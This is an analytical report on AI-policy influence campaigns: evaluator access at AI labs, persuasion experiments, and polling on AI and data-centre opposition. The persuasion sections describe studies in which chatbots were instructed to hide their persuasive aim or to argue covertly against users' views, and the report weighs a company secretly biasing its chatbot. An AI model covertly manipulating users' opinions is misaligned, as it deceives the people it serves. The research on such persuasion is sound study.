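Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal systems might be able to tell the public what happens inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

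Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the state. A bank can't remove them, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and METR can criticise a release but not stop one.

Limits on publishing matter most when evaluators find a serious problem. If they find one two weeks before a launch and the company asks them to wait two months, customers and legislators will make their first decisions without the findings, even if the evaluators eventually publish every word. A redaction is much more harmful if the evaluators can't tell readers that it removed something important.

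Even so, this is hard to dismiss as publicity without action, because the company is giving critics the means to embarrass it. METR has also shown that it will disagree in public. Mowshowitz reports that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. The low-risk finding doesn't contradict the November statement, which is mainly about the systems Anthropic is trying to build next.

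### Broken promises and changed minds

In May 2025 Anthropic revised the security standard in its scaling policy so that it no longer covered theft by some employees who already had access to the relevant systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who drew attention to the change, considered it a substantial weakening. A company may have a good reason to relax a rule just before it has to meet it, but it has an incentive to do so either way.

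The stated reason should also be something the company couldn't have known earlier. Competition doesn't qualify, because Anthropic already had fierce rivals in 2023, and a unilateral pause is meaningful only if the others keep going. The absence of regulation is a better reason, because in 2023 Congress seemed fairly likely to pass a law that would bind everyone, and by February 2026 it had not.

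Dropping the pledge is therefore only moderate evidence of bad faith. If a sincere company in Anthropic's position would have dropped it 60% of the time and a cynical one 90% of the time, someone who had thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 40%. In an honest failure, a company would spend the money, miss the target and admit that it had missed. OpenAI could have made its 20% promise look like an honest failure by publishing how much computing power the team received.

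It is more damaging for a company to keep taking credit for a promise it has withdrawn. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Anthropic defended its record by pointing to its scaling policy, which City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* describes as setting out "when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". That description fits the conditional promise that remains. But a reader who remembered the 2023 version would have assumed that Anthropic still had to stop if its safeguards fell behind, a commitment it had dropped seven months earlier.

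## Experiments: do disguised sponsors and frightening messages change minds?

The investigators who exposed hidden AI campaigns could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. Experimenters can measure a message's effect by deciding at random who sees it. Any later difference in opinion between the people who saw it and the people who didn't should come from the message. The drawback is that participants have agreed to pay attention, unlike people scrolling past an advertisement.

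### Front groups before and after exposure

In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (2007), the communication researcher Michael Pfau and colleagues tested messages from groups whose names hid a corporate sponsor. The messages moved opinion in the sponsor's favour, at least in the short term. When the researchers exposed the deception, the gain faded and people turned against the company. Warning people about such campaigns in advance gave them some protection.

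Exposing a front group probably has a much weaker effect outside the laboratory, where most people who read an exposé never saw the campaign. A front group may therefore still help its sponsor after it is exposed. If it sways a million people and 50,000 of them later learn who paid, the sponsor keeps up to 95% of the support it gained.

Charles Cho and colleagues tested fake grassroots ("astroturf") websites in *Astroturfing Global Warming* (2011). Some students browsed sites modelled on those of industry-funded groups that questioned whether humans cause global warming, and others browsed sites modelled on those of real environmental groups. The students who used the astroturf sites ended up less certain about the causes of warming. However, they visited the sites only because a researcher had asked them to, and the experiment doesn't show how long their doubts lasted.

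### Why distrust doesn't cancel doubt

A website can make readers less certain even if they distrust it. For example, someone who is 90% sure that humans are warming the climate might find a site that denies it. They think there is a 75% chance that the site is a paid mouthpiece, which would deny it whatever the truth, and a 25% chance that the writers are honest experts. Honest experts would deny it 80% of the time if humans were not responsible and 20% of the time if they were. The reader's confidence should fall to about 88%, compared with 69% if they fully trusted the site.

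Distrust therefore blocks most but not all of the effect, and the distrust may fade. People sometimes remember an argument after forgetting where they read it, which psychologists call the sleeper effect, so a reader who forgets that the site looked dubious has less reason to stay at 88%.

People also judge arguments partly on their merits. *How interest groups influence public opinion* describes an experiment in three European countries on TTIP, a proposed trade deal between the European Union and the United States. Participants read weak or strong arguments, some of them attributed to a named business association or environmental group. The arguments mattered more than the sources. One reason may be that many readers barely noticed the source. Among people who had just read the business association's case for the deal, only 42% to 45% said that the association strongly supported it, compared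 with 31% of people who had read nothing from it.

It may also be easier to make people doubt a belief than to make them surer of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether chatbots could strengthen or weaken people's existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the study found no evidence that they could raise it. If that holds for other kinds of message, it helps whoever gains from uncertainty, as the tobacco companies did. An AI company that wants legislators to wait only needs the public to be unsure whether the danger is real. A safety group has the same advantage when it wants people to doubt a company's assurances.

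### What people do when they learn the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on disclosure. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each chatted with a bot about one of 60 policies. The bot argued for the policy, supposedly on behalf of a campaign, and was told not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. One group got no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label plus the bot's actual instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

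| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the bot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The label made no practical difference, probably because almost everybody already knew they were talking to a machine. Reading the instructions beforehand only halved the effect, even though they revealed that the bot would try to persuade people and hide that it was doing so. Reading them also made people rate the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it.

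In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as effective when participants were told that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

People may mind concealment more than self-interest, which would reconcile these results. The bank in Herweg's experiment and the business association in the trade experiment both had obvious interests, and knowing about them changed little. The front groups Pfau studied and the chatbot Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested had hidden something, and people reacted when they found out. The organisations that left OpenAI's child-safety coalition over its funding reacted similarly. But the experiments differ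 in too many other ways to prove this, since choosing a fund is not much like forming a view on a law.

If this explanation is right, a line of small print naming the sponsor will do less than supporters of disclosure laws hope. The label would have to tell people what the sponsor wants from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that campaigns would fill in such labels themselves, so somebody would have to audit them for honesty. They also caution that the labels may have less effect as people get used to them.

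Campaigns that use AI openly may still be viewed less favourably. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to imagine that a campaigner or a chatbot had contacted them about an issue, and it reports penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade. But in the label experiment, people who had talked to the bot were no colder towards it when it carried the label, so what people say they would resent is a poor guide to how they react in practice.

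### Do extinction stories distract people?

Critics such as Kayser-Bril argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people and published their plans before collecting data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

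Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias. People were already much more worried about the present harms. The theory that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms therefore looks wrong for ordinary readers, at least after one brief exposure.

Kayser-Bril's complaint was mostly about politicians, though, and a parliament's time is limited in a way that a reader's capacity for worry isn't. A committee that has time for ten hearings on AI and spends six on extinction has four left for everything else, even if its members care about bias as much as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. To test that, researchers would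 have to study agendas and budgets.

### Which fears make people act?

A campaign to influence legislators needs people who will act on their worries. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a preregistered experiment on 3,467 British adults. Each read about one or more harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm was the most mobilising theme. On an index that set its score at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

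A smaller study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), found much the same when it tested messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about extinction had the least. The paper suggests that extinction messages did poorly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths and have trouble imagining exponential change.

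Both tests came from organisations with a stake in the results. The paper's co-authors include the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI's risks. Social Change Lab sought money for experiments of this kind on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, and promised findings that AI safety campaigners could "use immediately". Its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and a sceptic might connect this with the top score for environmental harm. But an organisation looking for effective messages has good reason to measure them accurately, and the finding about extinction was unwelcome to many of the campaigners the research was meant to help.

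More importantly, the results may be out of date. The research ended before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made extinction a topic on television news. People who found the idea remote in March might have reacted differently in October.

These findings count against the claim that safety groups talk about extinction because it is the best way to stir up the public. Someone who knew this research and cared only about a message's effect would talk about children, jobs and electricity bills. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements talked about those topics, so the charge of choosing a message for its effect fits them better than it fits the warnings of extinction.

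There is much less public evidence about the industry's messages. Build American AI and its rivals may well test their advertisements but have little reason to publish the results, and independent experiments on the claims about beating China or a single national rulebook are hard to find. The closest is an experiment on AI and energy by the economist Abel Brodeur and others. Favourable messages raised support for subsidising AI-enabled technology and made people keener on appliances that use AI. Unfavourable ones raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Messages can therefore affect enthusiasm for AI as well as fear of it, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether warnings about China would make people oppose a state safety law.

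### When a machine does the persuading

Chatbots make persuasion almost free for campaigns, which have always had to pay for persuaders' time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with people who had strong incentives to persuade, including prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

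| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | About 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. People could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information.

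The effect on opinion faded, however. In September 2026 the researchers went back to 2,782 participants, most of whom had taken part about ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate test, people received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional fundraisers raised it by under 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people got a new bonus four and a half months later.

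*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that got people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues note that information-dense conversations, which work best on attitudes, work less well on political action.

All these participants had agreed to take part in a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most laboratory experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it.

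Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of a certain economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

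This is reassuring for anyone who fears that an AI company might secretly bias its chatbot against regulation. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, and probably even fewer discuss AI law. But the 21-point shift from the open conversation depends on people agreeing to have it. If one user in twenty agreed, the average across all users would move by about 1 point, the same as with stealth. The comparison may also overstate the open conversation's advantage if the researchers measured its effect straight away. If that effect faded as fast as those in Hackenburg's experiment, 21 points would shrink to about 3 by the following year.

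A 1-point shift could still matter if it applied to the hundreds of millions of people who use the most popular chatbots. A few AI companies already have that reach, which no campaign can buy. But using a chatbot to shift opinion would be a large risk for them, because its hidden instructions can leak, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants wanted campaigns punished for much milder conduct.

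Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the striking results from experiments have not carried over to real life at all. That may be too strong, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to notice. But if every political consultant could move voters by 13 points, there would probably be some sign of it by now. Simon (2026) argues more cautiously in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that models are persuasive but that turning this into influence may be harder.

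### Letters to legislators

A campaign could also use AI to imitate the public instead of persuading it. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, sent more than 30,000 emails about policy to roughly 7,000 American state legislators. The language model GPT-3 wrote some of the emails and people wrote the rest. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was less than two percentage points below the rate for the human-written ones. GPT-3 was primitive by current standards, so a modern model would probably do at least as well.

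The experiment shows that legislators' offices couldn't reliably spot AI-written letters, or didn't try, but not that the letters influenced policy. A reply may be a standard paragraph from an aide that thanks constituents for their views without committing the legislator to anything. Kreps and Kriner also compared AI-written letters only with human-written ones. To find out whether letters affect votes, they would have needed to send none to some legislators and then track how all of them voted.

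The letters are more likely to lose their value as evidence, which in Lyon and Maxwell's model depends on campaigning being costly. When a sponsor can produce ten thousand different letters for a few dollars, a sensible legislator will start to discount them all, including those from constituents who spent an evening writing. Phone calls and visits will count for more, at least until callers are as easy to fake.

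### From the laboratory to a real campaign

Ordinary political advertising has small effects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by an average of 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that leading chatbots were more persuasive than standard advertisements in experiments. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. But most campaigns about AI still rely on videos and posts, which can't respond to a viewer's objections.

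The campaigns run by Urban Legend, the influencer marketing firm, give a rough idea of what such posts could achieve. The influencers had 14 million followers between them, equal to about 5% of American adults. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a single written message from an AI moved opinion by about 7 points. If the posts worked as well as that, and on the very generous assumption that every follower was a different American adult and read a message, average opinion across the country would move by just under 0.4 points. In the same research, around 40% of the effect of a conversation remained after a month, which would reduce the national shift to about 0.15 points, too small for an ordinary poll to detect. The real figure is probably much lower.

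Repetition could keep the effect from fading, but nobody yet knows whether repeated messages add up or just annoy people. Opponents can also reply. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The chatbots could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Both sides in the fight over AI have money for replies, so some of their spending should cancel out. But a correction works only on people who see it, and a hidden campaign may go unanswered if it runs on sites that opponents don't read.

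A well-funded campaign might therefore move national opinion on AI by a fraction of a point, or perhaps by a point or two if it ran for months and met little opposition. It could have a considerably larger effect on an obscure subject, such as export licences for a particular chip, where few people already have a view, or in a single district, where it can reach the same voters repeatedly. It might also change which AI issues people think about without changing their opinions on them, an effect most of these experiments would have missed. A sponsor trying to pass or block a bill would probably find it cheaper to convince a few dozen legislators that the public already agrees.

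## Opinion surveys: did campaigns cause the public's worry?

If a well-funded campaign moves national opinion by only a point or two, it can't easily explain the changes pollsters have recorded since 2022. In eight months, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. Opposition to local data centres later rose by even more. Surveys can't show how opinion would have changed without the campaigns, but they do show when it moved, which countries are most worried, and what people say worries them.

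### Fourteen points in eight months

Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned than excited. By August 2023, 52% were. The figure has barely moved since then, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Pew also found 37% in 2021, but it worded the question differently that year.

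Some specific worries have grown while general worry about AI stayed flat. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Far fewer people fear for their own job. Echelon Insights' *February 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 33% of working voters were concerned that AI would eliminate their job within five years, and only 14% were very concerned.

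Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) scores 13 subjects by subtracting the share of people who expected AI to do harm from the share who expected it to do good. Privacy scored lowest, at −63, followed by children's safety online at −50 and jobs at −46. Only medical research had a positive score, +41.

Fear of extinction is also common, but it did not rise as the safety movement's budgets grew. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 43% in June 2025. YouGov conducted both polls well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

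Until that resignation, few voters treated AI as a priority. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% chose it as the biggest issue facing the country, while 29% chose the cost of living.

### When opinion moved

The general rise in concern was over by August 2023. The Brockmans made their gifts to Leading the Future in September 2025, and the Future of Life Institute began its "Protect what's human" advertisements in February 2026. Both campaigns started at least two years after the rise ended, so neither can have caused it.

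The free publicity of spring 2023 fits the timing better. That spring, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction. Their warnings may well have frightened some people. But millions also tried ChatGPT for the first time that year, and Pew's figures can't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of using ChatGPT.

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but Pew's figure did not rise. This is decent evidence against the idea that the money caused general worry about AI, though opposing effects could have cancelled out. Safety groups might have raised concern by three points while the industry lowered it by three. Or concern might have fallen without the campaigns, as people got used to chatbots. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 54% of people who had not used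 AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the most frequent users. If using AI makes people less worried, concern should have been falling for three years, and something must have kept it up. But people who already liked AI may use it more.

### The turn against data centres

The pollsters' own figures don't quite support Lichtenberg's claim that Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup had all identified February and March 2026 as the months when opinion turned against data centres. Gallup first asked the question in March 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026), so it can't have measured a change. Echelon found 46% opposed in February, short of a majority, and changed the question before asking again in June.

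Heatmap, a climate news outlet, did record its first majority in February. But its previous poll was in August 2025, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), so the majority could have formed at any time in between. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found a majority by early December. Gallup (2026) and the other pollsters recorded these levels of opposition to a data centre in people's own area:

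| Pollster | Opposed |
|---|---|
| Change Research | 26% (March 2025), 52% (December 2025), 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap | 42% (August 2025), 51% (February 2026), about 70% (May), 75% (August) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July) |
| Gallup | 71% (March 2026) |
| Echelon Insights | 46% (February 2026); in June, 62% for an AI data centre and 53% for one that powers searches and video |

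Joining these figures into one trend line would be a mistake, because differences between the polls would look like changes in opinion. In March 2026 Gallup found 71% opposed, while Annenberg, polling at almost the same time, found 49%. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and in the summer a quarter of them did. Gallup did not offer that answer, and its question mentioned AI.

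Within each series, though, opposition clearly rose. In Change Research's polls, it grew by about three points a month from March 2025 to April 2026, without any obvious jump. In Heatmap's, it grew by one and a half points a month until February, then by more than six a month until May. The rise therefore began in 2025 and may have accelerated in the spring of 2026. The two series are not fully independent, because Embold Research, which runs Heatmap's polls, belongs to Change Research.

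Opposition had already doubled by the time the Future of Life Institute's advertisements appeared, and those were mostly about children and work. Change Research found that awareness of data centres spread around the middle of 2025, as large construction projects and the public hearings about them became visible. In March 2025, most voters had heard little or nothing about local projects, but nearly a third of those who gave a substantive answer in their own words already mentioned energy demand. Mike Greenfield, who runs Embold, told Pluribus News that the growth in opposition was "mostly about energy costs".

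Annenberg's two surveys also give reason to doubt that fear of AI in general caused the turn against local data centres. Opposition rose by 12 points between the surveys, but there was no significant change in the share who expected AI to harm the country or the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it (68%).

Still, people's views of data centres and AI are connected. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. The researchers concluded that people judge the other facilities on their own merits but judge a data centre by their opinion of the AI industry. Echelon's June poll also suggests a connection, since voters objected more to an AI data centre than to one for searches and video. But Change Research found nearly the same opposition to local construction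 whether or not its question mentioned AI. One explanation is that Echelon's voters compared both kinds of data centre in the same list, whereas most people who read "data centre" in 2026 think of AI even unprompted. If so, a campaign that worsened opinion of AI companies could still have added to local opposition.

### Worried countries and popular worries

Differences between countries only partly fit the idea that campaigns caused the public's worry. The United States has the most expensive AI campaigns and some of the most worried people, and concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). But in Pew's 2025 survey, Italians were as concerned as Americans, and Australians nearly as concerned, although neither country had anything like Leading the Future or the American safety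 groups' advertising. Even before ChatGPT existed, Ipsos had found that Americans were much gloomier about AI than the Chinese.

Americans do stand out in their opposition to data centres. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) calls the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon at the moment" and attributes much of the difference to Democrats. (Public First is a British research firm, not the American network of super PACs with the same name.) But the United States also has more data centres than any other country, and its local governments hold hearings where residents can object. Campaigners might also spend their money in America because Americans are already receptive.

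A comparison within the country would be more informative. The Future of Life Institute started its advertisements in five states, so a researcher could have surveyed those states and similar ones before and after the campaign. If worry rose by six points in the five states and four points elsewhere, the campaign might have caused two of those six points. But with 1,000 people in each group each time, the margin of error on that difference would be about six points. To detect a two-point effect, the researcher would need nearly 10,000 people in each group each time, or about 38,000 interviews in all. No sponsor seems to have published such a study.

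Some of the public's worries match campaigners' themes. The Future of Life Institute's advertisements were about children and jobs, two of the three subjects with the worst scores in Annenberg's survey. But the institute was probably following opinion more than leading it. Neither side made its large campaigns mainly about privacy, which scored worst of all, or electricity, which people mention constantly when they talk about data centres.

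The survey evidence on competition with China, the industry's favourite theme, is harder to interpret. Build American AI spent heavily on telling people that America must beat China, and Annenberg found that people expect AI to have a bad effect on US competition with China, by a margin of 38 points. The message may have failed, and people don't see AI as an advantage, or it may have worked, and they are afraid that China will win.

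All this evidence makes it unlikely that campaigns created most of the public's worry. It can't rule out that they added a few percentage points, or that they sustained worry that would otherwise have faded.

### "Not organic and local"

In May 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said that opposition to data centres was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) found the same suspicion among wealthy technology investors, many of whom had money in AI. In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026).

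The most specific accusation came from Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in Stratos, a planned 40,000-acre data centre in Utah. O'Leary said there was "irrefutable" evidence that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that he later admitted he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. One of the organisations, Alliance for a Better Utah, had supposedly received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but its tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in each of the previous ten years.

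Some Chinese operations were real. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts whose operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips about electricity prices. A private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients probably ran the accounts. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no engagement. OpenAI's conclusion that the operation failed is more credible than it would be coming from an opponent of data centres, because OpenAI needs data centres and would have gained from showing that China was behind the resistance to them.

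In August X announced that it had found 200 suspected Chinese accounts that had posted about data centres and energy in a way it considered manipulative, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Despite the headline, these were only one in a thousand of the 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that his team hadn't "found much" on the subject. The analytics company Graphika said that Americans were leading the online opposition, according to WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*. Graphika also found Facebook pages, often run from Bangladesh, with AI-generated images against data centres, but their owners may only have wanted advertising revenue.

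Much of the other evidence consists of Chinese and Russian outlets repeating American news. A widely reported analysis by Alethea, which sells threat intelligence, included pro-Russian accounts that reposted footage from the American broadcaster PBS. Richards points out that most of this material was true. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", although the company had warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition".

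The claim about donors is better documented, but the inference drawn from the records is weak. The Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show* (2026) lists nearly $40 million from foreign donors to groups that signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium on data centres. Almost $14 million of it came from the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss. The groups include the Sierra Club and Greenpeace USA, which work on many other issues, and the article doesn't show that any of the money was for opposing data centres. Wyss's foundation says its grants had nothing to do with the letter. The Bull Moose Project's total for AI "doomers" had the same flaw. Change Research also found majority opposition in the same month as the letter, so the letter can't have produced that opposition.

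In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) acknowledges that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party has funded fringe American groups that now campaign against data centres, and that these groups have helped block a data centre in one or two places. But many angry residents also helped, and Masley thinks their opposition is far greater than any foreign contribution.

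Residents have also acted against data centres. Hundreds gathered in Box Elder County to protest against the Stratos project, and O'Leary agreed to shrink it to a quarter of its planned size. More than 530 counties and towns have restricted or banned data centres. VanderHart (2026) reported in August that two-thirds of Oregon voters supported a temporary block on new data centres for AI. In November, voters across the country rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure.

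Sincere opponents can still be wrong about the facts. One resident of Oneonta, New York, blamed data centres for an electricity bill that rose from $250 in October to $529 in July, but air conditioning may account for some of the difference. But the complaint that households subsidise data centres has a basis. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that customers in seven eastern states were paying for most of $4.3 billion in power lines that utilities had planned solely to connect private data centres.

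### Polls as campaign material

A poll is a cheap way to persuade legislators that the public agrees with the sponsor, and the sponsor usually has a lot of freedom in writing the question.

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, both published polls of the state's voters. The AI Policy Institute, which favours strict rules, told respondents that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused "catastrophic harm" and they had not taken "appropriate precautions". It found 59% in favour and 20% against. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047, told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency and could fine "small startup companies" that failed to carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that such rules might drive jobs out of California. It found 28% in favour and 46% against,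 with the rest undecided.

The institute's description was closer to the bill, but it didn't mention costs, and few people will say a company should escape liability for a catastrophe it carelessly caused. The Chamber's description was misleading, because hardly any small startup could afford to train a model expensive enough for the bill to cover. The two results differ by 57 points in net support, mostly because the polls described the bill so differently.

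Preemption can also be described in two ways. A pollster could ask whether companies should follow "one clear national standard" instead of fifty conflicting sets of rules, or whether Congress should stop states from protecting children from chatbots. I expect most people would support preemption when asked the first question and oppose it when asked the second. Neither wording specifies what the federal standard would require or whether states could go further, which are the points that divide Congress.

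In the summer of 2026 the two sides ran similar polls about data centres. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which campaigns for AI rules, asked voters how concerned they were about each of a list of harms, including noise, water use and higher electricity bills. At least 73% were concerned about each one. The results are useful for seeing which harms bother people most, but they can't show whether voters think the benefits are worth it, because the list contained only harms. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested eight arguments in favour of data centres. It also reported that 42% of voters became more supportive on hearing that a project could improve the electricity grid.

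Echelon's June poll measured the change in opinion directly, instead of asking people whether an argument had moved them. Voters said whether they would support an AI data centre in their community, read six arguments for data centres, and answered again. Opposition fell from 62% to 58%. The arguments differed from the Rainey Center's, but a four-point shift is much more typical of persuasion.

Some sponsors say openly what they want a poll to achieve. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo for the environmental group Climate Power, says that decision-makers have "a unique opportunity" to push for data centres that run on wind and solar power. Narrative Insights' *Nexus Pulse* (2026), from a communications firm, describes "a short window for leaders to define the narrative". A sponsor with a plan like this has little reason to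 publish a poll that undermines it, though that doesn't make the published figures wrong.

Before relying on a sponsored poll, a reader can check a few things:

1. Find the full question, including anything people read just before it. If the sponsor hasn't published it, ignore the result.
2. Check whether the question describes the bill accurately and gives either both sides' arguments or neither's.
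3. See whether people could answer "neither" or "not sure", since leaving those out can add many points to both sides.
4. Compare the result only with earlier answers to the same question from the same pollster.
5. Give little weight to claims that an argument or endorsement would make people "more likely" to support something.
6. Look for a poll on the subject by someone with no stake in it. On whether to regulate AI at all, Echelon gave voters an argument on each side in February, and 65% chose regulation while 22% thought it could do more harm than good.
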